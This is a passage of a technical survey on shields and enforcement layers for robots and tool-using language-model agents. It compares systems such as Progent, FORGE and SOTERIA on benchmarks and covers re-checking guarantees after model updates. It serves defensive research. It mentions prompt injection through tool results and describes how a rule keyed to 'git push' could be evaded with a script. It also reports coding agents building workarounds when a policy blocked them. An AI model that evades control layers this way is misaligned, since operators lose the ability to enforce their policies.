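A division can also assign a robot more braking than it can deliver. Suppose two robots must brake by a total of 3 m/s², and the second can brake by at most 2. A split of 0.6 and 2.4 then fails, although a split of 1 and 2 would work. The problem gets worse when one robot has to avoid several others at once. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, recalculate the shares at every step to give the robot with the least room to manoeuvre as much margin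 as possible. Each of their shares is a robot's fraction of the total contribution, so the split of 0.6 and 2.4 corresponds to shares of 0.2 and 0.8.

Any shares that sum to 1 provably preserve the safety condition, as long as every robot can meet its own share. In simulations of 6 to 12 robots with different acceleration limits, equal shares left at least one robot without a valid input in 51% of steps. Recalculating the shares reduced this to 6.2%, close to the 5.6% for a central filter. The number of runs with a safety violation fell from 118 to 24 out of 160.

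That is a big improvement, but 15% of runs still broke the safety rule. The method also brings back some central control, because one computer has to track every robot's state, calculate the shares and broadcast them.

### Why a share of the effort is not a share of the blame

Papers on safety filters often call these shares "responsibility". Remy and colleagues define an agent's responsibility as its willingness to deviate from its preferred action to keep others safe. This describes how agents divide the evasive effort, which may be unrelated to fault.

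One way to divide the duty is by auction. *Allocating Corrective Control to Mitigate Multi-agent Safety Violations Under Private Preferences* (Corbin, Li and Rogers, 2026) has robots bid for "avoidance credits", which sum to 1 and entitle them to keep closer to their planned course. If two robots must together supply 3 m/s² of braking and the first wins 0.8 of the credits, it supplies only 0.2 of the braking, or 0.6 m/s², and the second supplies the other 2.4 m/s². The auction gives more credit to robots that value it more, which is sensible if one of them has an urgent delivery, but it does not take into account which robot created the danger.

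Shares of responsibility can also be estimated from observed behavior. Remy and colleagues estimated them from people in a driving simulator who had to swap lanes quickly. When fitted to runs in which a faster car came from behind and overtook, their model gave the faster car less responsibility, because the slower driver had usually given way. Yet they suggest that a human expert might say the car behind should yield. A model trained on drivers who give way to aggressive ones will assign aggressive drivers less responsibility.

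The estimates also depend on the goals assumed for each driver. In *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, Remy, Chang and Leung (2026) studied a real intersection and assumed that every driver wanted to reach 10 m/s. A driver who slowed down to look for a house number could therefore appear to be making way for others. The researchers had no independent record of each driver's true share of responsibility, so they tested the model by how well it predicted the cars' movements.

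Counterfactual responsibility depends on what each robot could have done. Suppose braking by 3 m/s² would have been just enough to prevent a collision, and the second robot did not brake at all. If the first robot could have braked by 3 on its own, it is responsible in Naumov and Tao's sense, even though it delivered its full share of 0.6. If neither robot could brake by more than 2, neither could have guaranteed safety alone, so neither is responsible, even though the second contributed none of its share. Whether anyone deserves blame for the second robot's failure to brake also depends on its cause, which may have been worn brakes or a braking message that never arrived.

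## Enforcing rules on language-model agents that use tools

Language-model agents act by calling tools, which are functions that send an email, pay a bill or edit a file. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, and the surrounding software runs the call and returns the result. Almost everything the agent does to the outside world passes through these calls, so designers put the enforcement layer there. They write rules about calls, and the layer checks each proposed call, and sometimes the whole sequence so far, against those rules. Designers can't compute a winning region, as they would for the braking robot, because nobody can write a complete environment model for an agent that reads arbitrary emails and talks to customers.

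Companies usually already have such rules in a policy document that they include in the model's instructions, but the tools often don't enforce them. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied a simulated airline help desk whose tools would run any well-formed call, including a cancellation that the policy forbids. In 78% of the agent's failures, the database ended up wrong without any tool returning an error.

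### A refund rule as an automaton

Suppose a shop's agent must never issue a refund before an identity check, or refund more than the order was worth. To enforce this, the layer has to remember whether the customer has passed the check and how much of the order it may still refund, *m*. At the start the customer is unverified and *m* is 0. Three events change the state:

- When the identity tool reports that the customer is the order's owner, the customer becomes verified.
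- When the order tool first returns the order's value, *m* takes that value.
- When a refund of *a* goes through, *m* falls by *a*.

The layer permits a refund of *a* only if the customer is verified and 0 < a ≤ m.

In an allowed run, the agent looks up an $80 order, the customer passes the identity check, and the agent refunds $50. The layer permits the refund and reduces *m* to $30. In the following run, it blocks two calls:

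| Proposed call | Outcome | Verified afterwards? | *m* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | Value is $80 | No | $80 |
| Refund $50 | Blocked: no identity check | No | $80 |
| Check identity | Passed | Yes | $80 |
| Refund $50 | Permitted | Yes | $30 |
| Refund $50 | Blocked: only $30 left | Yes | $30 |

A layer that compared each refund with the order's value, and kept no running total, would have paid out $100 on an $80 order.

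The automaton can enforce rules correctly only if the facts it receives are correct. An agent's statement that it has verified the customer should not change those facts, so the layer in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) updates them only from real tool results and the user's own messages.

Small differences in wording also matter. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, formalise an airline's refund rule roughly as

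∀ refund c ∃ lookup c′: c′.result ⇝ c.amount ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation,

where ⇝ means that the amount depends on data the lookup returned. This stops the agent from inventing a figure. It does not cap the refund, because twice the fare also depends on the lookup.

The refund rule is a safety property and the layer controls the refund call, so the layer can enforce it. Unlike the braking robot's shield, the layer needs no lookahead. It can wait until the agent attempts a forbidden call, because refusing a refund never breaks the rule. Refusal can still cause harm, for example, if the agent has already canceled a customer's booking when the layer blocks the refund.

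### What each design can check

The simplest designs check the proposed call. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a set of conditions and a response. For example, before any money transfer, the layer asks the user to confirm if the recipient is not a family member. Other responses stop the agent or run a predefined action. A rule can also ask the language model to reconsider its plan, which returns the decision to the model. The conditions are small programs that can also read the earlier steps of the run, so AgentSpec could enforce the refund rule if someone wrote the code to keep the total.

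Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lists the tool calls an agent may make, with limits on their arguments, and blocks all others. A language model writes the list from the user's request and revises it as tool results arrive. This is risky because a tool result may contain instructions planted by an attacker (prompt injection). Progent therefore uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can all be true together, to check whether a revision would permit any call that the old list did not. If so, the revision needs approval, as 6% of revisions did in one set of tests. For the refund, a list might permit payments of up to $80 on this order. Two payments of $50 would each fall within that limit, unless the model lowered it after the first.

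Reddy and colleagues' checks, which they call gates, also read the database. Each gate is a short function that takes the tool's name, its arguments and the current records, and returns "allow" or "reject". Reading the records helps when the error comes from the user. In one task, the user gives false information to get a cancellation. The agent handled this correctly in all 16 runs with the gates and in at most one of 16 without them.

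But the records can change between the check and the write. For example, a colleague might refund the same order by hand. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) forced such changes in a real database. A layer that checked first and wrote separately made unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as a layer with no check. Refusing to write whenever the record's version number had changed prevented every unsafe write, but it also blocked 80% of writes when the change was harmless. The best method put the safety condition inside the write, as in "deduct $50 if at least $50 remains". It made no writes that were unsafe under the conditions its designers had declared, and it blocked none of the harmless cases, but it let through all five hazards that those conditions left out.

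Some rules depend on where information came from. An email to an outside address may be fine if it summarises a public document, but a leak if it draws on a secret file. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which records messages, tool calls and results as a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced. Rules written in Datalog, a logic language for databases, trace an event's history by following the arrows backwards. One rule blocks an external message if its history contains both untrusted input and sensitive data.

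The graph can span several agents. If one agent checks identity and another pays refunds, a rule can require that the payment's history include the successful check. However, FORGE also blocks some safe actions. A language model's output may depend on anything in its context, so FORGE draws an arrow to that output from every message the model has received, and one untrusted document can taint everything that follows.

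Temporal monitors treat the whole run as a timed log. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, write rules such as

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ⧫ approved(a)),

which means that at every moment, any destructive action must have an approval somewhere in its past. The logic also handles deadlines, such as a requirement that consent to export data be less than 24 hours old. They applied the rules to recordings of agents and blocked nothing.

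SOTERIA adds a plan, which a language model writes before the agent calls any tool. The plan is a flowchart of the intended calls and the conditions for each branch. An automated program verifier then checks that every call meets the tool's stated requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path obeys the rules. For example, a cancellation plan fails if it skips the check for flights already flown. The planner then gets the error and tries again. While the agent works, a monitor checks each proposed call against the rules and the run so far. If the monitor blocks a call, the plan shows the agent what to do instead.

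This design is the closest of these to a shield, because the verifier looks ahead using a description of what each tool returns. It can handle a rule such as "after writing a file, read it back", which no check on the write alone can enforce. But if the agent departs from the plan, the monitor can detect only at the end that the file was never read.

### Violations prevented and work lost

Several studies used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with written policies. Others used AgentDojo, where agents handle email, banking and travel tasks while some tool results contain planted instructions. In the table, each arrow goes from the agent's result without the layer to its result with it.

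| Study and layer | Agent's model | Test | Violations or successful attacks | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, AgentSpec | GPT-5.4-mini | τ²-bench airline | 29 → 8 | 48% → 60% |
| He and colleagues, SOTERIA | GPT-5.4-mini | τ²-bench airline | 29 → 0 | 48% → 60% |
| He and colleagues, SOTERIA | Claude Opus 4.6 | τ²-bench airline | 11 → 0 | 64% → 88% |
| Reddy and colleagues, gates | GPT-4o-mini | τ²-bench airline | not counted | 29.6% → 42.0% |
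| Palumbo and colleagues, FORGE | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro | τ²-bench airline | not counted | 74.7% → 81.5% |
| Palumbo and colleagues, FORGE | GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| Shi and colleagues, Progent | GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| Yu and colleagues, Progent | Gemma 4 26B | AgentDojo banking | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
| Yu and colleagues, NOMOS | Gemma 4 26B | AgentDojo banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |

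Blocking calls helped agents complete the airline tasks. Reddy and colleagues think this is because a forbidden write usually ruins the task, so stopping it gives the agent another chance. Most of the gain came from tasks where a gate had blocked something, and the gain reappeared in a second set of 750 runs. GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they didn't repeat that test, and the lower end of the confidence interval for the improvement is close to zero. Gates didn't help in a retail version whose tools already reject forbidden calls.

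On AgentDojo, every layer prevented some legitimate work. Progent did much worse in Yu and colleagues' banking test than in its designers' test, which covered more kinds of task and used a different model. Most of the attacks that still succeeded came in tasks where the user had asked for a payment without naming the account, so a policy written from that request could not specify the right account. NOMOS takes its rules from the bank's policy document and blocked those attacks, though in one case it blocked the legitimate payment too.

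Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a simulated household robot. It eliminated hazards in all ten categories, including breakages, which had occurred in 79% of the relevant tasks. Completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. But the researchers had written the rules from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, so these results provide little evidence about hazards nobody had listed. FORGE's test with several agents is useful because there was a clear permission to enforce. Without FORGE, agents assessing drug safety made 40 unauthorised database queries over 15 runs. With it, they made none and still got all 15 answers right.

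Most wrong blocks can come from a single rule. Reddy and colleagues compared 320 blocked calls with the correct solutions and found that 63 of the blocks were mistakes. Of those mistakes, 40 came from the baggage gate, which blocked only 42 calls, while none came from the cancellation gate, which blocked 161.

A correct block doesn't guarantee recovery either. In one airline task, the agent failed all five attempts because it kept running into the same rejection. SOTERIA's plans are meant to help agents recover, and with Opus the gain was large. Its record of zero violations is less impressive, since the monitor enforces the same rules that the researchers used to count violations. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer planning attempts, SOTERIA completed 50.8% of airline tasks without a violation and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference within the margin of error. On a set of long file-handling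 tasks, Opus completed 30.2% without an enforcement layer and 18.6% with SOTERIA, although only 11.6% of the unguarded runs both succeeded and followed the rules. Planning also raised the cost of an airline task with Opus from about 32 cents to 80 cents.

### When the log lacks what the rule needs

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five generic rules requiring prior approval for deleting things, disabling protections, moving money, sending data out and operating devices. They then replayed AgentDojo recordings of GPT-4o against these rules. At least one rule fired in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%, with a 95% interval from 22.0% to 37.8%), a result cited by Zheng and colleagues, among others. The rules also fired in 70.1% of successful attacks and in 71.8% of the attacks in STAC, a collection of attacks built from chains of calls that look innocent individually.

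The figure is accurate but easy to misread. In AgentDojo, the user sends a single message at the start and never has a chance to approve anything. A rule against deleting without approval therefore flags every deletion, and a simple keyword filter would give the same results. The figure also counts how often rules fired in recorded runs, whereas a live agent that was blocked might have asked for permission and continued.

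The results differ when users can reply. In 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, the user had given explicit permission before the agent changed anything. The refund rule likewise depends on what the record contains. If staff check identity by telephone and nobody records it, the layer will block every refund.

More specific rules did better even on the AgentDojo recordings. For banking, Kekatos and colleagues replaced "no transfer without approval" with "no transfer to an account that hasn't appeared in the customer's records". The share of harmless runs flagged fell from 44% to 24% (from 11 to 6 of 25 runs), while detection of successful attacks fell only from 79.2% to 70.0%. The sample of harmless runs is small, but pooling recordings from many models confirmed the improvement.

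The new rule created a weakness, because an attacker who can put text in front of the agent may be able to make an unknown account look familiar. In simulations, this attack defeated the rule in 94% of the banking runs it would otherwise have flagged. Trusting only values returned by lookups the agent had actually made stopped the attacks tested, with no loss of detection.

Kekatos and colleagues examined three benchmarks, none of which records real timestamps, so nobody can use them to test a rule about expired consent. The researchers propose that every logged event have twelve fields, including the time, the source of the data, an approval identifier and the state before and after the event.

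### Turning a written policy into rules

A company's policy may run to hundreds of lines, and one option is to have a language model translate it into rules. Wang and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's o1. The generated rules caught 87% of risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. For a household robot, 96% of what the rules flagged was hazardous, but they missed 29% of the hazards.

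Yu and colleagues' compiler repaired or rejected 37% of the draft rules for the airline and 13% of those for the retailer because the rules could not work as written. One draft turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a block on every tool, including the tools that authenticate users. In the refund example, the agent would have to pass the identity check before it could run it. A larger, more capable model made some of the same kinds of mistake.

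Simple comparisons with the list of tools and their arguments catch such defects, but not a rule that runs correctly and expresses the wrong policy. By replaying old recordings, Yu and colleagues found a rule from development that refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in runs that had gone well. A rule that is too weak is harder to spot because it doesn't block legitimate calls. One of their rules let an attacker's calendar entry through.

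After these checks, the compiled rules cut the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline domain and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. This is a strong result for a largely automatic method, but it doesn't prove that the rules match the policy.

Other teams rely more on people. Palumbo et al. state that a language model's translation carries no formal guarantee, and they check that every requirement has a rule and every rule has a source. He et al. went through each policy clause by clause, which took a few hours per benchmark and produced between 24 and 41 rules. They still had to correct some rules and add others while auditing their results. Some clauses can't be translated into rules at all. A gate can compare a refund with a price, but it has no way to test whether a customer's reason is "reasonable".

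### What the guarantees cover

| Layer | What it guarantees | What the guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | A call that meets a rule's conditions triggers the rule's response | Correctly coded conditions, and a response that prevents the harm |
| Progent | The set of permitted calls never grows without approval | A sound initial list and a careful approver |
| Gates | A call that a gate rejects does not run | A correct gate and records that stay the same until the write |
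| FORGE | An action that the policy denies never takes effect | A monitor that intercepts every relevant action, and an accurate record of events and their influences |
| Temporal monitoring | The verdict follows from the formula and the log | A complete log with each action correctly classified |
| SOTERIA | Every path through a fully verified plan obeys the rules, and the monitor blocks calls that would break them | Tools that behave as described, and accurate records of their results |

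Shi and colleagues prove the property listed for Progent, but it gives little protection if the operator has set the system to approve every request automatically. The gates have a different loophole, which is that a call goes ahead if its gate crashes. Reddy and colleagues chose this so that programming errors wouldn't block legitimate work. For temporal monitoring, one of the monitors that Kekatos and colleagues used has a machine-checked proof of its algorithm, and it gave the same results as three other monitors on every STAC case. That rules out most errors in evaluating the formula, but it can't show that the formula was the right one.

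None of these systems proves that its rules express what the company meant. A shield computed from an environment model doesn't prove this about its specification either, but it guarantees more about the world. If the model is right, the robot never hits the wall and always has a permitted action. The refund layer guarantees only that no refund call goes out unless its records show a passed identity check and enough money left on the order. If the identity tool accepts an impostor, the layer can allow the refund without violating that guarantee.

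In return, the designer doesn't have to model customers, emails or the language model. The checks still apply if the company replaces the language model, although a new one may trigger them more often and recover less well.

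## Re-checking the shield after the agent is updated

Shields computed from an environment model also survive a change of agent. In the definition used by Heck and colleagues, a shield takes the run so far and the agent's proposed choice, and returns the choice to carry out. The agent's policy is not one of its inputs. Write T(π) for the behaviour that results when policy π runs under the shield. The shield is safe if

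T(π) stays within the risk limit for every policy π,

where π can be any way of choosing among the model's actions, including random choices and choices that depend on the past. Retraining only replaces one π with another, so the guarantee still holds and nobody has to prove it again. The braking robot's table of permitted speeds works for any network, even one that always proposes speed 3.

A threshold shield may need re-checking after an update because the total risk depends on how often the agent takes the risky actions that the shield permits. If retraining makes the agent take them more often, the risk measured before the update is out of date.

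A shield built from a log of the old agent's behavior stays safe for any agent, but it is fitted to the old agent's habits. If the old agent was reckless on the left at the junction and the new one does better by taking its risk on the right, the shield will always block it from doing so, and the designer has to build another shield from a new log.

### What an update can still break

Suppose an update lets the braking robot reach speed 4, which the shield's table doesn't list. If the shield allows unlisted actions, a robot moving at speed 3 eight cells from the wall can choose speed 4, which leaves it four cells away and unable to stop in time. If the shield blocks unlisted actions, the robot is safe but never uses its new speed. A recomputed table would permit speed 4 when the robot is at least 11 cells from the wall.

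Designers of language-model agents face the same choice when they add a tool. In FORGE, the operator sets a default decision for actions that no rule allows or denies. Even with the same tools, an updated model may perform an action in a way the rules don't anticipate. Palumbo and colleagues describe a coding agent that must not publish its code until security scans have covered every recent edit. The rule detects publication by looking for "git push" in the agent's command, so an updated model could probably get past it by putting the command in a script and running the script. Palumbo and colleagues also note that moving the policy to another coding assistant requires a new list of that assistant's editing and publishing tools.

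The braking table also assumes a new decision at every step. Suppose a larger network decides only every second step, and the shield checks only when the network decides. At four cells from the wall and speed 2, the table permits speed 2 because the robot could still brake at the next step. But the slower network makes no decision at that step, so the robot moves two cells twice and hits the wall. Running the shield at every step would prevent this crash.

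FORGE has a similar weakness because it assumes that it has recorded all the events a piece of software produces before anything uses them. If an update makes one function run several tasks in parallel, FORGE may evaluate an action using an incomplete history.

An update can also change what an action means. If the new network numbers its outputs differently, "2" may now mean speed 3, and the shield will check the wrong speed. SOTERIA catches this kind of change only when a tool's result no longer fits the tool's description. It compares the two and aborts the run if they disagree, because its proofs about the plan rely on the description.

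Even if the guarantee still holds, the agent may stop being useful. In the *Snake* experiments, the simple agent trained without a shield won barely half its games after one was added. Overly strict rules can also stop an agent from doing legitimate work. Palumbo and colleagues tested one policy that refused any consequential call once the agent had read untrusted content. Their agent completed 33.2% of legitimate AgentDojo tasks with the policy and 83.7% without it.

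### Shields that depend on one network

Some enforcement layers save computing time by using facts about a particular network. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 agents to steer around obstacles in a simple two-dimensional world and picked the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, yet a verifier found inputs that would make each one behave unsafely. A full shield prevented every collision. It overrode only 5% to 11% of actions, but it had to check all of them, which multiplied computing time by 31 to 40.

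Their method runs the shield only where the network might need it:

1. Split the space of possible inputs into regions, and sample each region to estimate whether the network behaves safely there.
2. Run a formal verifier on the regions that look safe. If it finds a counterexample, reclassify the region as unsafe.
3. Merge the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 on average, into fewer and larger ones. This may sweep in some safe inputs, which costs time but not safety.
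4. Optionally, describe the unsafe regions with a shorter logical formula. Corsi and colleagues left this out of their timings because it ran slightly slower.
5. While the agent is working, run the shield only when the current input falls in an unsafe region.

The shield then ran on 29% to 45% of steps, and computing time fell by 41% to 65%. In a second task, where a robot navigated without a map, it fell by about 20% to 71%. Corsi and colleagues skipped formal verification in this task, so those regions are only probably safe.

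The verified regions apply only to the network that was verified. After retraining, the new network may choose a bad action in a region where the shield is off, so an engineer has to repeat the first three steps. Verification took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per network on a cluster with 160 processors, and the other steps took minutes. The shield took less than three seconds to compute. It does not depend on the network, so an engineer can keep it and run it at every time step until the new regions are ready, if the robot can tolerate the delay.

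Old regions are probably a poor guide to a new network. The five navigation networks differed only in their random starting weights, yet the shield ran on 1.3% of steps for one and 61.7% for another. Light fine-tuning may change the regions less, but the old proof wouldn't cover the fine-tuned network.

Rules chosen by watching one agent fail raise a milder version of this problem. In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) studied failed runs of coding agents and wrote rules to make the agents more reliable. One rule stops an agent from opening a damaged database before copying it. Three GPT-5.6 models (Luna, Terra and Sol) each got a different set of rules. Terra's set raised the success rate from 39% to 61% on the 14 tasks it covered. The database rule would still work after an update, but a new model may make mistakes that none of the rules covers.

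Learned guards can lose accuracy when the agent changes. *ReAP* (2026) presents a monitor that predicts a robot's failures from camera images and the robot's proposed movements. It uses nothing from inside the robot's network, so engineers can attach the monitor to a different network without redesigning it. It did worse on a policy it had not trained with, though its performance stayed fairly close to the original. An integrator would still need to recheck its alarm threshold.

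### When another agent is updated

A shield on robot A treats robot B as part of the environment. Let T(s, a, b, s′) be the probability that actions *a* and *b* together lead from state *s* to *s′*, and let π_B(b | s) be the probability that B picks *b*. A's environment model is then

P(s, a, s′) = Σ_b π_B(b | s) · T(s, a, b, s′).

Retraining B changes π_B and therefore P, even if A stays the same. Suppose B has learned to swerve left 99% of the time in the corridor, and A's shield allows a risk of up to 5%. If A also swerves left, the risk is 1%, so the shield permits it. If the retrained B goes left only 60% of the time, the real risk is 40%, but A's shield still calculates 1%. The guarantee held only under the assumed model, which B's update has made wrong.

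A shield that accounts for everything B might do, like the one for the stopping corridor, avoids this problem unless B gains an action that the model lacks. However, A can never swerve under such a shield.

A contract is less restrictive. As with the line of cars, B's owner can retrain B freely as long as B's shield stays in place. When the robots belong to different firms, the contract should probably also require notice of any change to the shield, since A's engineers may have no other way to find out.

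### One policy with several language models

Replacing one language model with another changes an agent more than most retraining does, so it is a demanding test of an enforcement policy. Reddy and colleagues chose their four gates while testing GPT-4o-mini and kept them unchanged for GPT-5.2. Palumbo and colleagues used the same airline rules with three models.

| Layer, on airline tasks | Agent's model | Where it blocked at least one call | Success without → with the layer |
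|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | GPT-4o-mini | 83 of 250 runs | 29.6% → 42.0% |
| Gates | GPT-5.2 | 43 of 250 runs | 61.2% → 71.6% |
| FORGE | Claude Opus 4.5 | 12 of 50 tasks | 78.5% → 86.0% |
| FORGE | GPT-5.2 | 19 of 50 tasks | 63.0% → 77.5% |
| FORGE | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 of 50 tasks | 82.5% → 81.0% |

The gates blocked GPT-5.2 about half as often as GPT-4o-mini, but it still attempted a forbidden write in 17% of runs. The two models that FORGE blocked most often succeeded more often with it, while Gemini succeeded slightly less often. Gemini's drop came entirely from tasks in which FORGE had blocked nothing, so Palumbo and colleagues attributed it to chance.

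He et al. ran SOTERIA with the same specifications on four models. None committed a violation, but success on airline tasks ranged from 60% to 88%. The models also had to write the plans, which probably explains part of the spread. With the planning already in place, adding the monitor raised the share of tasks completed without a violation from 50% to 60% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% for Gemini 3 Flash.

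In the same tests, AgentSpec missed 8 violations with GPT-5.4-mini, 14 with Gemini 3 Flash, 21 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7 with Opus. An integrator whose rules cover only part of the policy can't assume that a new model will break the uncovered part as rarely as the old one did.

Models also differ in how they respond to being blocked. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a layer that blocked a call and issued a warning led Gemma 4 26B to make about ten extra tool calls and DeepSeek V4 Flash about six. The models seldom retried the blocked call, doing so about 4% of the time even for the type of rule where retries were most common.

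*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison, testing 12 coding agents, each a model paired with a harness (the software that runs its tool calls). All 12 worked under the same operating-system policy, which limited network access, made most files read-only and removed administrator rights. Every agent did worse, but in different ways. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its costs rose by 167%. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell by 18.0 points, while its costs rose by only 16%. Some of the drop in success occurred because seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the policy.

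About a third of runs hit at least one block. The agents rarely gave up, and most of the added failures were timeouts or wrong solutions. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 of Luna's runs and found that nearly all the extra cost came from building workarounds, such as compiling a tool from source. This persistence is tolerable when the operating system enforces the policy on every process. It is more worrying when a rule recognises actions by their names, because a persistent agent may find a way around the rule that its author missed.

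A new harness requires a new test even if the model's weights stay the same. Moving Luna from its usual harness to Grok's cut its success rate from 72% to 35% without the policy, and from 54% to 26% with it.

### Deciding what to redo

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) compares the original and retrained agents with the same gate switched on and off, counting the runs in which the gate refuses at least one call. This comparison would suit most updates, and it helps to distinguish an agent that has learned the rule from one that keeps attempting calls the gate refuses. The test cases should be new, but in one of the study's tests, 13 of the 41 had also appeared in the training data of one of the retrained agents.

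If the shield's environment model is itself learned, updating that model also puts the guarantee in doubt. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of such models, warns that existing methods for adapting them do not show that the new version keeps every property of the old one. It recommends regression tests, staged releases, a way to roll back, and logging the model version with every intervention. It found little direct evidence that re-certification can yet be automated.

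| What changed | Recompute | Retest | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nothing for a shield that is safe for every policy; the verified regions for a verification-guided shield | Task success, frequency of blocks, learned guards, and total risk under a threshold shield | Specification, environment model and winning region |
| Action set, tools or timing | Environment model and winning region; rules that name particular tools | Default for unlisted actions, and whether every route to the harm passes through the layer | Specification, if it describes outcomes and not tools |
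| Sensors | Mapping from readings to states; the winning region if the agent can now distinguish fewer states; any verified regions | Accuracy of the mapping | Specification |
| Other agents | Nothing if the shield allows for all their actions or their own shields still enforce the contract; otherwise the environment model and winning region | Whether they still behave as assumed | This agent's weights and specification |
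| Rules, for instance after a change in the law | Automaton, winning region and any verified regions | Old runs known to be acceptable, task success and frequency of blocks | Environment model, unless a new rule concerns something it omits |

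## Keeping the guarantee when conditions differ from the model

A shield can lose its guarantee even if nobody changes the agent, because the world may stop matching the model. The braking robot's table assumes a dry floor, but on a wet one braking can fail and leave the robot's speed unchanged. When the robot is five cells from the wall at speed 2, the table lets it keep that speed. It moves to three cells from the wall, tries to slow to speed 1, slips, and moves two cells instead of one. It is now one cell from the wall at speed 2 and will crash even if the next braking attempt works.

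The designer can recompute the shield for a floor where one attempt may fail. A slip does most harm on the first attempt, when the robot is fastest, and costs it v′ extra cells. The shield therefore permits v′ only when

d > v′(v′ + 1)/2 + v′ = v′(v′ + 3)/2.

The shield now allows speed 2 only when the robot is more than five cells from the wall, and speed 1 only when it is more than two cells away, so a robot five cells away must slow to speed 1. The new guarantee covers only a single slip. At six cells the shield still allows speed 2, and a robot that then slips twice in a row hits the wall.

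On the wet floor, the model is wrong about the dynamics, meaning how the world responds to actions. A model can also be right about the dynamics while the robot's estimate of its own state is wrong, or an assumption the model makes about the environment can stop being true. Each of these three failures needs a different remedy.

### How sure is the slip rate?

Instead of allowing a fixed number of slips, the designer could measure how often braking fails and set a limit on risk. Let *p* be the slip rate. If the robot keeps speed 2 at five cells and then brakes as hard as it can, it crashes when the first attempt fails, or when the first works and the next two fail. The risk is

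p + (1 − p)p².

Suppose the robot slipped in 20 of 1,000 trials. With p = 2%, the risk is about 2.0%, and a shield with a 5% limit permits speed 2. But 1,000 trials don't determine *p* exactly. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the true rate lies within

√( ln(2/α) / 2n )

of the measured rate with confidence 1 − α after *n* independent trials. At 99% confidence, the true slip rate could be as high as about 7.1%. The risk would then be 7.6%, so a cautious shield blocks speed 2. If the robot had slipped in 200 of 10,000 trials, the upper limit would be about 3.6% and the shield could permit it.

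The upper limit also depends on the formula used to calculate it. Hoeffding's inequality does not account for the fact that rare events vary less than common ones. The Clopper–Pearson interval, computed from the exact binomial distribution, gives an upper limit of about 3.4% after only 1,000 trials, low enough to permit speed 2.

A real model contains many such probabilities, and the guarantee depends on all their intervals being correct at once. For 100 probabilities and 99% confidence overall, the simplest method requires 99.99% confidence in each interval. The Hoeffding limit from 1,000 trials then rises to about 9.0%.

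### Robust shields

An MDP whose probabilities are intervals is called an interval MDP. It is a common kind of robust MDP, where each action has a set of possible probability distributions. To compute the risk, the shield assumes that an adversary picks the worst distribution from the set:

r(s) = minₐ max_{P ∈ 𝒫(s,a)} Σ P(s′) · r(s′).

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in June 2026, combines this calculation with a violation budget. Its main theorem states that if the learned sets contain the true probabilities, every agent that follows the shield stays within the risk limit. The adversary may choose differently at every step, so the theorem also covers a floor whose slip rate changes over time, as long as the rate stays within the interval.

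The guarantee no longer holds if the slip rate falls outside the interval. The confidence level covers only the chance that an unlucky sample misled the designer about the floor used in the trials. More data can make the shield more fragile by narrowing the interval. If rain raises the slip rate from 2% to 6%, the new rate is still inside the Hoeffding interval from 1,000 dry trials, but outside the one from 10,000. To cover changes in weather, the interval has to include data from bad weather or a deliberate margin.

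The designer also has to know which outcomes are possible. If the robot never slips in 1,000 trials, the Clopper–Pearson interval still includes slip rates up to about 0.5%, and no number of trials can prove that an outcome is impossible. The paper therefore assumes either that the designer has a full list of possible outcomes or that every possible outcome has at least a known minimum probability. If the list omitted slipping, the guarantee would no longer hold, however carefully the designer measured everything else.

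The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and *Pacman*, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields built from point estimates, which treat the measured rate as exact, often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit at small and moderate sample sizes. Those built from intervals met the limit but were very restrictive when there were few samples. In a slippery version of *Pacman*, the intervals were at first so wide that no shield could meet the limit. With more data, the rewards of the interval-based shields approached those of a shield that used the true probabilities.

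Each safety figure came from three training runs with only 15 test episodes each, so the theorem is better evidence than the measurements. The method also needs a simulator that can try every action in every state. For a warehouse robot, that would include repeatedly braking too late in front of a wall.

### Learning the probabilities behind the shield

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in August 2026, does not use such a simulator. The agent starts with a list of possible outcomes but not their probabilities. A shield restricts its actions while it learns, and a program recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes from everything observed so far. By default, the shield permits actions with at most a 5% risk over the next 100 steps. If no action meets that limit, it permits those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest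 action's.

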